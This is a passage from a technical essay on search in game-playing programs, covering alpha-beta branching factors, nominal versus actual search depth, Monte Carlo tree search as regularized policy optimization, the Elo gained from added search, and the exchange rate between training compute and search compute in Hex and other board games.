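A full chess tree searched to four plies has 1,544,760 positions below the root, and its effective branching factor, b, is 35. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta examines 35 positions at the first ply, 69 at the second, 1,259 at the third and 2,449 at the fourth. The total is 3,812, which gives a b of about 7.6. In deeper searches b falls toward the square root of 35, or about 5.9, and at twenty plies it is about 6.2. So b changes with depth even if the search method stays the same.

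A low branching factor can also come from a much riskier method. Plaat mentions Alex Bernstein's chess program from around 1957, which looked only at the seven best-looking moves in each position. A four-ply search of that kind is nearly the same size as a four-ply search with perfect alpha-beta.

| Four-ply search | Leaves | Positions beyond the start | Effective branching factor | Sure to find a minimax move? |
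|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full minimax | 1,500,625 | 1,544,760 | 35 | Yes |
| Alpha-beta, perfect ordering | 2,449 | 3,812 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Seven moves per position | 2,401 | 2,800 | 7 | No |

Alpha-beta skips only moves that it has proved irrelevant, whereas a search that keeps the seven highest-ranked moves in each position skips the rest because they look bad. If the winning move is a queen sacrifice that ranks eighth, the second search will never consider it. The effective branching factor measures how narrow a search is, and a low value can come from either good move ordering or careless omissions.

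### What "depth 20" means

Modern chess engines combine both kinds of pruning and also search some moves deeper than others. With *late move reductions*, an engine searches the moves at the end of its ordered list less deeply than the rest. *Extensions* add a ply or more to lines that seem critical, such as those where a player gives check. Most engines also keep searching past the last ply until no captures are pending, because evaluating a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces would be misleading.

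The depth that a chess engine displays is only nominal. *General terms*, in the documentation for Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, defines depth as the counter of the iterative deepening loop. It adds that this counter has no simple connection to the depth actually searched, and that the deepest lines usually go well beyond it. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* likewise defines depth as the number of half-moves that a search "nominally" looks ahead.

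These searches must be highly selective to reach the depths reported for them. In a forum discussion, *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?* (2023), a user reported that Stockfish reached 50 plies from the opening position in ten minutes on an old processor, while most other engines reached 30 to 40. If Stockfish examined between one and ten million positions per second, its effective branching factor was only about 1.5. Alpha-beta alone, even with perfect move ordering, could not reduce the branching factor below 5.9 in a tree with 35 moves per position.

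Another participant in the discussion called depth "a mostly meaningless number if you compare it between engines", because an engine with enough pruning and reductions can easily reach a huge depth. Someone else quoted the Chessprogramming wiki's warning that programs such as Junior and Rybka interpret depth in their own ways. *Selective depth* is meant to show how far the deepest lines go, but it has the same problem. In a forum thread titled *seldepth*, one engine programmer wrote that each engine's author is entirely free to define it.

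Plaskett's puzzle, a famous chess problem, shows the gap between nominal and actual depth. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave Stockfish 14 a corrected version in which White can force checkmate in 30 plies. A full search to depth 30 would have found the mate, but Stockfish needed a nominal depth of 37, which took about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. The solution includes a sacrifice that leaves White with fewer pieces. Maharaj and colleagues think Stockfish probably put this move near the end of its list, so that late move reductions cut short the lines that follow it.

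Depth is also an incomplete measure of optimization because it leaves out the evaluation function's contribution. Maharaj and colleagues describe the neural network that Stockfish uses for evaluation as a "search depth multiplier", because its developers trained it to predict what the older evaluation function would return after a search of moderate depth. Two engines that both search twenty plies ahead can therefore differ in how much earlier search went into training the functions that score their leaf positions.

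Depth is a more useful measure within a single engine. Searching more plies usually makes the engine play better, by an amount measurable in Elo, though there are exceptions.

### How many bits fit in one move

However deep it searches, the program finally plays one move. If the default is a random legal move, the best of 35 moves has p = 1/35, and choosing it is worth

log₂ 35 ≈ 5.1 bits

This is the ceiling whether a search has 2,449 leaves or 180 million. Random play averages about 1.3 of these bits, so no search can add more than 3.8 on average. In a position with three equally good moves, finding one of them is worth only 3.5 bits.

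Searching more leaves in a game tree doesn't add legal moves, so doubling the number of leaves can only make the program more likely to pick the right move out of the same 35. Best-of-N has no such ceiling if scores vary continuously, because each sample is a new candidate that may be better than all the earlier ones.

Tree size also exaggerates differences between games. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so a full four-ply tree has around 3.9 billion leaves, about 2,600 times as many as in chess. But the ceiling on optimization from choosing one move, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of legal moves, rises only from 5.1 bits in chess to 8 bits in Go.

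A different default distribution would move the ceiling, but a larger search still could not raise it.

A chess player can exceed the single-move ceiling over a whole game because the choices add up. Forty moves at 5.1 bits each come to about 205 bits, which corresponds to a tiny target of one in 2^205. This total grows with the number of decisions, but it stays the same whether the program examines a thousand positions per move or a billion.

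The total is also only an upper limit, because adding up the choices measures how specific a sequence of moves is, and many different sequences may lead to the same result. For example, a game might have three turns at which only one of the 35 moves keeps the win, and 37 at which any legal move does. Random play would then keep the win once in 35³ games on average, so keeping it counts as 15.4 bits. Against an opponent so weak that random play wins half the time, a win counts as one bit, no matter how many moves it takes.

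### Monte Carlo tree search

The programs discussed so far have a depth setting, though its meaning is loose. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained through self-play on chess, Go and shogi, has a budget of N *simulations* instead. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds the tree one position at a time and concentrates on the moves that have done well so far. A neural network estimates the value of each new position and assigns a probability to each legal move. These probabilities, called the *prior*, are the program's base policy.

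Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe the procedure. Every simulation starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest score, where

score = average value so far + C × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

The total is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and C is a constant that controls exploration. The simulation continues down the tree until it reaches a position that is new or ends the game. The program then adds the value of that position to the average of every move along the path, reversing the sign where the opponent was to move. Once the budget runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

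The second term of the score is a bonus for moves that have a high prior or few visits. Suppose a position has two moves, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and C = 1.5. The first move has a value of 0 and the second a value of 0.2, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, but the program counts the second value as 0 until it tries the move. The two scores are level after eight visits to the first move, so the program first tries the second move at about the ninth or tenth simulation. With priors of 0.999 and 0.001, that would take about a thousand simulations. A search with a small budget may therefore never try a good move to which the network gives a low prior.

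The tree grows unevenly, so it has no single depth. LCZero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, still displays one, but the *seldepth* thread describes it as an estimate. In *Depth used from LC0 vs depth of Stockfish*, Romano (2019) noticed that LCZero showed depth 4 where Stockfish showed mate in 8, and asked whether LCZero counts full moves instead of plies. Jonathan Rosenthal replied that the two numbers are not at all comparable because the engines use fundamentally different search algorithms.

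### The price of leaving the prior

AlphaZero's scoring rule came from experiment. According to Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, nobody had fully derived it from the older rules for which guarantees exist. But Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let π be the share of visits that each move receives. As the number of simulations grows, these shares approach the distribution that maximizes

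expected value under π − (C/√N) × KL divergence between the prior and π

This is the simplified form that Frankston and Howard use. The first term rewards putting weight on moves with high values, and the second is a penalty for departing from the prior. Because the penalty's weight is C/√N, a hundred times as many simulations make it ten times smaller. (The penalty averages over the prior, whereas the KL divergence used earlier for best-of-N averages over the answers after selection. Both are zero when nothing has changed.)

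The solution has a simple form. Each move gets the weight

π(move) = (C/√N) × prior / (u − value)

where u is the one number above all the values that makes the weights add up to 1. For the two moves in the example, this condition is a quadratic equation. At N = 100, C/√N is 0.15, and the equation is

0.135/u + 0.015/(u − 0.2) = 1

The solution is u = 0.2352, so the second move gets a weight of 0.015/0.0352, or about 0.43. The table gives the second move's weight for other budgets, and for cases where its value is equal to the first move's or 0.2 lower.

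| Simulations (N) | Second move better by 0.2 | Values equal | Second move worse by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

(The first row describes the formula only, since a real search with one simulation has visited a single move. For large N the approximation is good.)

When the values are equal, the second move stays at its prior of 0.1 for any number of simulations. The values determine how far the search departs from the prior, within a limit set by N. With 10,000 simulations, the KL divergence from the base policy, in the sense used for best-of-N, is about 2.8 bits if the second move is better, 0.1 bits if it is worse, and zero if the two are equal.

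In this formula, the weights depend only on the difference in value multiplied by √N/C, so a difference a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many simulations to shift the weights by the same amount. For example, a second move that is better by 0.02 gets a weight of 0.43 at 10,000 simulations, the same weight that a second move better by 0.2 gets at 100 simulations.

These calculations treat the values as fixed and known. In a real search, further simulations also change the estimates, and the result can be no better than those estimates. On Plaskett's puzzle, LCZero examined 60 million positions without finding the checkmate. Maharaj and colleagues report that 92.5 percent of those positions followed from a capture that had a prior of 15.8 percent and does not force mate. The winning move, a sacrifice, had a prior of 7.4 percent and received 7.4 percent of the search. The penalty for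 departing from the prior was by then negligible, but LCZero would not rate the sacrifice highly until its search reached the entire checkmate, and until then nothing directed more of the search to that move.

Stockfish could solve the whole puzzle and LCZero could not. When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for LCZero, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, about a ninetieth of the roughly 500 million Stockfish needed from the same position. Neither result could have been predicted from the number of positions searched.

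### Equal numbers of simulations

Simulation counts are hard to compare between programs because they are reported without the constant C. Doubling C has the same effect on the penalty as dividing N by four, so two programs with the same network and the same N can differ widely in how far they move from the prior. The scoring rule matters too. Weichart derived rules that account for how much a move's results vary, and in tests on several benchmarks they matched or beat the rules they were meant to replace, without extra computation.

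Grill and colleagues modified MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, by replacing the visit counts with the exact solution of the optimization problem. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 possible actions, the modified program did much better when both versions ran five simulations per step. Visit counts are too coarse with so few simulations, since five visits can cover at most five actions. The two versions scored similarly from about 24 simulations on, and at 50 the modified one was only slightly ahead.

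A program can optimize this kind of objective without any search. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents KLENT, an agent for two-player games. Its neural networks estimate the value of each action directly, whereas AlphaZero uses a tree to do this. KLENT runs no simulations, but training still moves its policy toward better actions while controlling how far it moves from the previous policy.

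Measuring the budget in simulations or in time can change which of two searches looks more efficient. Frankston and Howard developed a variant that divides its simulations among the moves according to the prior, instead of adjusting after each result. This lets the network evaluate many positions at once. They played it against the standard search in the board game Othello, using the same network for both. With 256 simulations each, the variant lost by an average of 4 pieces over 64 games. With 512 simulations against the standard search's 256, it won by an average of 7.2. The standard search was more efficient per simulation, but it took about 2.3 seconds per game, while the winning variant took 0.18.

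## How much stronger does a larger search make a game-playing program?

The usual way to find out is to play a program against a copy of itself that has a different search budget. If nothing else differs, the score shows what the extra search is worth. The Elo formula converts the score into a rating difference. If s is the share of the points that one side wins, with a draw counting as half a point, then

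rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A score of 60 percent gives a difference of 70 points, and a score of 75 percent gives 191.

### One more ply

Ken Thompson ran the first experiment of this kind in 1982 with the chess machine Belle. Versions that differed by one ply played each other at depths from 3 to 8 plies, and the deeper version was better by 246 rating points on average. An extra ply seemed to help as much at greater depths as at shallower ones. Experiments over the next fifteen years, with Belle and four other programs, gave averages between 195 and 232 points per ply. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted that extra plies helped less and less in Othello and checkers, while in chess the deeper program kept scoring roughly 80 percent. They argued that chess had diminishing returns too, but that the programs'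 frequent errors and the length of self-play games concealed them.

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, objected that nobody had played enough games to tell. Thompson's matches had 20 games each and Junghanns's had 80. By Heinz's formula, a program that scores 75 percent over 20 games could have a true score from 56 to 94 percent, which is a lead of between 40 and 480 rating points. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and played the commercial program Fritz 6 against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The experiment eventually reached 3,000 games per match. *Self-Play* (Haworth, 2003) gives the full results.

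| Depths (plies) | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Elo gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 | 254 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 | 250 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 | 202 |
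| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 | 193 |

(The last column applies the Elo formula to the wins and losses alone.)

The gain from searching one more ply fell by about half. Haworth calculated more than 99.9 percent confidence that the deeper program's score declines when every second match is compared, though the difference between neighboring matches is sometimes too small to establish a decline.

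In the last match the deeper version still took 62 percent of the points, so a further ply helped noticeably even at 12 plies. (Depth here is Fritz's own nominal counter, and other engines define theirs differently.)

### Ten times as many searches

With programs modeled on AlphaZero, experimenters vary the number of simulations instead. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) did this with a network of 6.32 million parameters. At each number of simulations, the program played 100 games against each of two opponents, which were copies of Stockfish 13 restricted to a fixed number of positions per move. Its rating comes from the match that was closer to even.

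| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over previous row | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

With no search, the program plays the move to which the network assigns the highest probability. The first hundred searches per move produce half of the total gain of 1,593 points. The last increase, of 90,000 searches per move, adds 137 points.

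The slowdown at the end is less certain than it looks, because the opponents change from row to row. Against Stockfish at 50,000 positions per move, the program scored 45 percent with 1,000 searches and 65 percent with 10,000, a gain of 143 points rather than 189. A similar comparison against Stockfish at 100,000 positions gives a gain of 133 points for the last step. Against a fixed opponent, then, the last two tenfold increases added nearly the same number of points. Each match rating also has a margin of error of about 50 points.

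To save time, Braun's program also followed several lines at once at the larger budgets, four at 10,000 searches and sixteen at 100,000. It therefore chose each line without knowing the results of the others still in progress. In a separate test, following sixteen lines at once lowered the rating by about 235 points at 100 searches per move but by only 45 at 1,000, which is within the margin of error. The effect at 100,000 is probably small, but it would make the last gain look smaller than it is.

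In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) found no slowdown in the rating gained per doubling of search with a network of 3.45 million parameters. Its rating rose from 2,734 at 800 simulations to 2,967 at 12,800, with the four doublings adding 46, 59, 64 and 64 points. The ratings have margins of error of 76 to 115 points, though, so a mild decline in these gains could easily go unnoticed. Such margins misled Alsakka when a modified search appeared to play as well as the standard one in about a fifth of the time. In thousands of direct games, the modified search was about 200 points weaker at equal numbers of simulations.

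The gain from doubling a program's thinking time varies by program. In *time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 gained between 15 and 37 Elo points with each doubling from one second to sixteen. A weaker program can gain well over 100.

Search size still passes the weakest of the four tests, order, in these experiments, with one partial exception. The deeper version won every one of Heinz's matches, and both networks improved at every measured increase in simulations. The exception is Alsakka's trial of the same kind of network with alpha-beta search, where the rating leveled off at about 2,550 after six plies.

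### What the ratings depend on

Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every player in a pool would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. These differences come from results against particular opponents. Braun took the opponents' ratings from Meloni's *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (2021), which linked Stockfish to an older engine, Fruit. Fruit's rating came from a list that in turn relied on games between computers and people. A rating of 3,251 therefore depends on a series of comparisons, and a program with that rating wouldn't necessarily score as a human with the same rating would.

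A program's estimated Elo rating can depend on which opponent it plays. With 1,000 searches, Braun's program has a rating of 2,823 based on its match with Stockfish at 20,000 positions, and 2,925 based on its match with Stockfish at 50,000. The difference is almost as large as the gain from the last tenfold increase in search. It may come from chance, errors in the opponents' ratings or something about how the two programs play each other, and we can't tell from Braun's matches how much each contributes.

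Self-play avoids the need for outside ratings, but according to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, testing Stockfish against its own versions inflates the differences. One plausible reason is that two copies of a program share an evaluation function and much of their move ordering, so the copy with more search finds nearly everything its opponent finds and some of what its opponent misses. A rival with a different evaluation function would miss different things.

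The measured gain in strength also depends on the opening positions. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 with a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger when the games started from openings that favor one side, but only 72 points stronger with balanced openings, which lead to many more draws.

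A rating difference does not measure optimization power either. Suppose the default is the move that Braun's network would play without search. Without search, the network won 32 of 100 games against Stockfish at 1,000 positions per move, so a win over this opponent is worth about 1.6 bits. The ratings imply that it would score about one point in 1,800 games against Stockfish at 50,000 positions per move, so a win there would be worth at least 10.8 bits. The two values differ even though the program could use the same search in both games.

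### Why the gains shrink

Draws probably explain why extra depth helps less as programs search deeper. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe it does in chess, a program that rarely makes a losing mistake will draw against almost any opponent, so even a much stronger one can't score much more than half the points. In Heinz's matches, the share of draws rose from 30.5 to 53.1 percent, while the share of games the deeper version lost hardly changed.

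Leaving out the draws tests this explanation. In Heinz's data, the gain per ply then falls from 250 to 193 points, a decline of 23 percent instead of 47. The effect is clearer in matches between two copies of the engine Gaviota, one of which examined twice as many positions as the other. Adam Hair reported the results in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time*, a discussion among chess programmers. As the smaller search grew from 2,000 positions to 128,000, the gain from doubling fell from 194 points to 124. Without draws, it fell only from 265 to 245.

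Leaving out draws throws away information, since holding a draw from a bad position is an achievement. The Stockfish project's better method is to play each opening twice, with the colors reversed, and compare how many of these pairs each engine wins. *Useful data* gives enough results to apply this method to an eightfold increase in Stockfish 14's thinking time, with Stockfish 17 as the opponent. The table uses the openings that favor one side.

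| Stockfish 14's time before the increase | Gain in Elo | Gain in the pair-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move | 183 | 202 |
| 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move | 118 | 171 |

The ordinary Elo gain is 36 percent smaller at the longer time, while the pair-based gain is only 15 percent smaller. With balanced openings, the declines are 48 and 19 percent. Draws therefore explain at least half of the decline in both Fritz and Stockfish, but not all of it.

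Checkers fits this account, since perfect play is known to end in a draw. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, found that the original checkers matches were too short to establish diminishing returns. Fierz then repeated the experiment and reached the same conclusion as the original study.

Less frequent changes in the program's preferred move can't be the main reason that the gain per ply shrinks at depths of roughly 9 to 14 plies. Heinz describes two studies, one with the program Crafty and the other with Heinz's own program, DarkThought, that searched hundreds of positions one ply deeper at a time and recorded how often the preferred move changed. Crafty switched to a new move in 15 to 17 percent of positions at each ply from 9 to 14, and DarkThought's rate was still about 15 percent at 16 plies. Over roughly the same range of depths,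 Fritz's gain per ply fell from 134 points to 84. Less frequent changes may contribute at greater depths, because Steenhuisen later took Crafty to 20 plies and found that new best moves do become rarer.

A larger search can change a program's move without improving it much. Braun's network chose the same move with 600 searches as with 10,000 in 72.4 percent of positions, and many of the changes in the other positions must have been between moves of nearly equal value. Extra search had the most effect in contested positions and little in those that were already decided. Guid and Bratko used three programs to study more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and also found that diminishing returns depend on the value of the position and on the quality of the evaluation function.

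The decline also depends on whether one measures added depth in plies or as a proportion. A commenter on the Chessprogramming wiki argues that going from 5 plies to 6 is a larger relative increase than going from 11 to 12, so the gain from 5 to 6 should be compared with the gain from 10 to 12. By that standard, Fritz shows no diminishing returns. It gains 159 points from 5 to 6 plies and about 176 from 10 to 12.

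Depth isn't proportional to effort, however, so it makes more sense to measure how much work each ply adds. *Useful data* reports a search from the starting position in which Stockfish 17 examined 174 times as many positions to reach depth 20 as to reach depth 10, but only ten times as many to reach depth 30 as to reach depth 20. The average ply multiplied the work by 1.67 in the first stretch and by 1.26 in the second. At those rates, the Elo gain per ply could fall by half without any decline in the gain per doubling of positions. Part of the decline that Heinz measured may come from later plies adding proportionally less work, though Fritz's search may not have grown at the same rates as Stockfish's.

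With very small budgets, the gain per doubling can rise. The forum post *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes* reports a gain of 111 points when the search goes from 200 positions to 400, and 404 points when it goes from 800 to 1,600. After that the gains fall steadily, to 201 points for the doubling from 25,600 to 51,200. A formula fitted to the later part of such a curve would give badly wrong values for the beginning.

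### Equal budgets, unequal players

More search makes a given program stronger, but two programs with the same search budget can differ greatly in strength. Braun trained a smaller network, the student, on positions and search results from stored games. It has about 470,000 parameters, 13.4 times fewer than the original network, its teacher. With 10,000 searches per move each, the student has a rating of 2,697 and the teacher 3,114. If the ratings are right, the teacher would take about 92 percent of the points in a match at that budget.

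Because its network is weaker, the student needed nearly a hundred times as many searches as the teacher to play about as well. With 100,000 searches, the student's rating is 2,873, below the teacher's 2,925 with 1,000. At those same settings, the student scored 73 percent against Stockfish at 20,000 positions, and the teacher scored 67 percent. The factor varies between pairs of networks, so it can't be used to convert between small and large networks in general. An earlier student of almost the same size needed 850 searches to match its own teacher's 64, or about 13 times as many.

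The mismatch is greater between programs of different types. In *Leela vs Stockfish*, Mike (2019) had LCZero evaluate only one position per move, with no lookahead, and it scored 91.5 percent against Stockfish 10 at 750 positions per move. In Meloni's tests, LCZero reached a rating of about 3,000 with 100 positions, while Stockfish 13 needed more than 50,000 to reach the same level. Meloni puts LCZero's search at about a thousand times slower per position, so position counts greatly understate LCZero's work. The evaluation function matters a great deal even within Stockfish 13. At high budgets, the version with a neural network needed only a sixteenth as many positions to play as well as the version with the older, handwritten evaluation.

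Programs with the same network and the same number of simulations can also differ in playing strength. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compared several search rules in chess and 9×9 Go, using the same networks and simulation budgets for each rule. The standard rule that AlphaZero uses was the weakest in almost every setting. Every program used a single set of parameters for all budgets, so the results don't settle which rule is best.

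Search depth and the number of positions searched therefore can't be used to compare systems. They can't be used to compare tasks either, because the same increase improves play by different amounts depending on the game, the opponent, the openings and the kind of position. If a chess program and a checkers program each search one ply deeper than before, we can't tell from that alone which improved more.

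Neither the time nor the depth of a search accurately measures how much useful work a program does. Chess engines have a setting called MultiPV that makes them find several of the best moves instead of just one, which is useful for analysis but not for playing a game. According to *Useful data*, setting Stockfish 15.1 to find five moves lowers its rating by about 235 points when its time is fixed, because much of the search goes to moves it won't play. When the depth is fixed at 18 plies, the same setting raises its rating by 64 points, because the engine does extra useful work that the depth figure doesn't include.

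A run-time budget also omits the search used to train the program. Braun's network plays at 1,658 without search, well above random play. Braun estimates that training used about 100 billion simulations, as many as the finished program would use for a million moves at its largest budget.

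## How much search can training replace in board games?

Training a network on the results of search, as was done with Braun's chess network, improves its base policy, so later searches can be smaller. In board games, researchers can vary training and search separately and measure how far one can replace the other.

### How AlphaZero learns from its own searches

During training, an AlphaZero-style program plays against itself and runs a Monte Carlo tree search before every move. Braun gives an example in which the network at first gives the highest probability to a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply and shifts its visits to a safer move. The program stores the position, each move's share of the visits and, after the game, the result. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the visit shares and its evaluation closer to the result.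 The next games use the updated network, so their searches start from better move probabilities.

This method goes back to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which learned Go from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) calls the search a "policy improvement operator" because it usually favors much stronger moves than the network does on its own.

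The two-move position from the discussion of tree search shows how the improvements add up. By Grill and colleagues' formula, 100 simulations raise the better move's share from 10 percent to 43 percent. If the network learns this share exactly, the next search starts at 43 percent.

| Rounds of search and training, 100 simulations each | Network's probability for the better move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
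| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.94 |

A single search from the original network needs about 10,000 simulations to reach 0.93. Four rounds with 400 simulations in total do slightly better, and afterwards the network ranks the right move first without any search. However, the example overstates the benefit of training, because a real network learns the visit shares only roughly, and what it learns about other positions can disturb what it has learned about this one.

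Training made AlphaGo Zero's network almost as strong without search as an earlier version of AlphaGo was with it, but search still made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, searched using 176 graphics processors and was rated 3,144. At those ratings, the network alone would be expected to win about 37 percent of its games against AlphaGo Fan. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose by 2,130 points to 5,185.

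### Hex on seven board sizes

Measuring how much training can replace search requires varying the amount of each in the same game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size. The program MoHex can play it perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and rate everything else relative to that.

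Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved each network at several stages of training, which gave 2,800 snapshots. Each pair of opponents played 1,024 games, half with each color, and the games totaled about 700 million.

Jones's analysis uses the best rating any snapshot achieved for each amount of training compute. On every board size, this rating stays near random play at first, then climbs steadily and levels off at perfect play. During the climb, ten times as much training compute adds about 500 Elo points.

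Each step up in board size multiplies the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9×9 board needs roughly 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. The same amount of training may therefore produce perfect play on a small board and play no better than random on a larger one.

### The exchange rate

All of those ratings came from programs that searched a tree of 64 nodes, or positions, before each move. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the tree from 1 node to 512. A tree with one node contains only the current position, so the program relies on its network alone. As the tree grows, each snapshot's rating follows a *sigmoid*, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off.

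Many combinations of training compute and test-time compute lead to the same rating. On logarithmic axes, the cheapest combinations lie close to a straight line. Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a fifteenfold amount of test-time compute, which is an exchange rate of 15. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.2, the line is

log₁₀(test-time compute) = constant − 1.2 × log₁₀(training compute)

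where the constant depends on the rating. With 100 times as much training, the program can manage with 15 × 15 = 225 times less computation per move. If the cost per position stays the same, a program that needed 450 nodes now needs 2. A further tenfold increase in training can't save another factor of 15, because no tree has fewer than one node.

The savings are measured in arithmetic, and a better-trained network is often larger. If the new network takes ten times as much arithmetic per position, a 225-fold saving in arithmetic requires searching 2,250 times fewer nodes. Node counts alone would then overstate how much work the program has saved.

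The exchange rate between training and search depends on how much strength each adds. If ten times the training is worth 500 points and replaces fifteen times the search, then fifteen times the search should also be worth about 500 points, or roughly 130 per doubling. Where extra search adds less, the same improvement in the network replaces more of it, so a single exchange rate can hold only over a limited range. For Braun's chess program, the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, so a network 137 points stronger at the lower search level could have replaced the whole increase.

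The factors of 10 and 15 are similar, but they apply to very different amounts of computation. Suppose that training took 10¹⁶ FLOPs and that the program searches 512 nodes per move, with a network that uses 500,000 FLOPs per position (large enough to learn perfect play on the 9×9 board). Each move then uses 256 million FLOPs. Ten times the training takes another 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and saves about 239 million per move, so it reduces total computation only after about 380 million moves.

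Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised at how easily one kind of compute could replace the other. The paper's explanation is that a search at test time has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions the program might meet. This explains the huge difference in absolute amounts of compute but not why the two factors are so close, so the slope of −1.2 remains an empirical result.

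### Compute as a pool of strategies

The gain of 500 points per tenfold increase means a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the time. Jones compares this to a toy model, credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws 2,000 numbers and the other 1,000, each of the 3,000 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. If the players draw n and m numbers, the first player's chance of winning is n/(n + m).

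Each player in this model is doing best-of-N with a perfect selector. Jones suggests that Hex programs might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to their compute, with the better strategy winning, but for now regards the agreement between the model and Hex as only "serendipity". If the suggestion is right, training compute would measure the number of candidate strategies, and its logarithm would measure optimization in bits, much as log N does for best-of-N.

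The toy model matches the Hex results less closely than it first appears. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 × log₁₀ n has exactly an n/(n + m) chance of beating one rated 400 × log₁₀ m, so the model predicts a gain of 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The measured gain is 500 points, which means that a player with twice the compute wins 70 percent of games instead of the predicted 67. To fit the Hex results, ten times as much compute would have to give a player about 18 times as many strategies.

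If the pool grows as compute^α, each tenfold increase in compute adds 400 × α Elo points, so the model can fit any steady gain with some choice of α. Evidence that the pool is proportional to compute would have to show α close to 1 consistently across games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, calculate that α is about 1.3 in the Hex data. In their own experiments with two other games, it was 0.55.

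| | Elo per tenfold training compute | Growth of the pool | Score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 400 | 10 times | 67% |
| Hex | 500 | 18 times | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 3.5 times | 59% |

Compute therefore can't be converted into a number of candidate strategies, at least not in the same way for each game. The toy model is still a useful picture of why strength tends to grow with the logarithm of compute. But it describes only training compute, so it doesn't justify treating the nodes of a search tree as strategies in a pool.

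### Other board games

Of the two games in the table, Connect Four allows at most seven moves per turn and Pentago up to 288, because a Pentago player places a piece and then rotates a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs of many sizes for both games, repeated each training run six times, and rated 2,040 of the resulting players. In both games, Elo rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute until the programs approached perfect play, as it had in Hex. The slopes were nearly identical despite the difference in branching factor. Neumann and Gros don't know why their slope is less than half of that in Hex, but suggest the type of game or the design of the networks as possible reasons.

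Neumann and Gros also ran a partial test of the trade-off. Fully trained Connect Four networks of different sizes played each other with equal test-time compute per move, so the smallest networks got up to about 100 times as many simulations as the largest. Larger networks still played better up to a certain size, and that size increased with the compute budget per move. Neumann and Gros think this may be related to the exchange rate in Hex. But their experiment varied network size and gave each network as much training as it needed, so it doesn't provide a second estimate of the rate.

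Results from Go support the general form of the trade-off between training and search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) plots the ratings of several networks of KataGo, a strong open-source program, against the logarithm of the number of positions searched. The curves are nearly straight and parallel, so a weaker network needs a roughly constant multiple of a stronger network's search to play equally well.

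Without search, KataGo's latest network at the time played like a weak professional. Searching 512 positions per move added about 1,762 points and put it more than 600 points above the best human player. Between 8 and 512 positions, each doubling added about 240 points, nearly twice what the exchange rate implies for Hex. At that rate, a network 500 points stronger makes up for about a fourfold cut in search in Go, compared with a fifteenfold cut in Hex.

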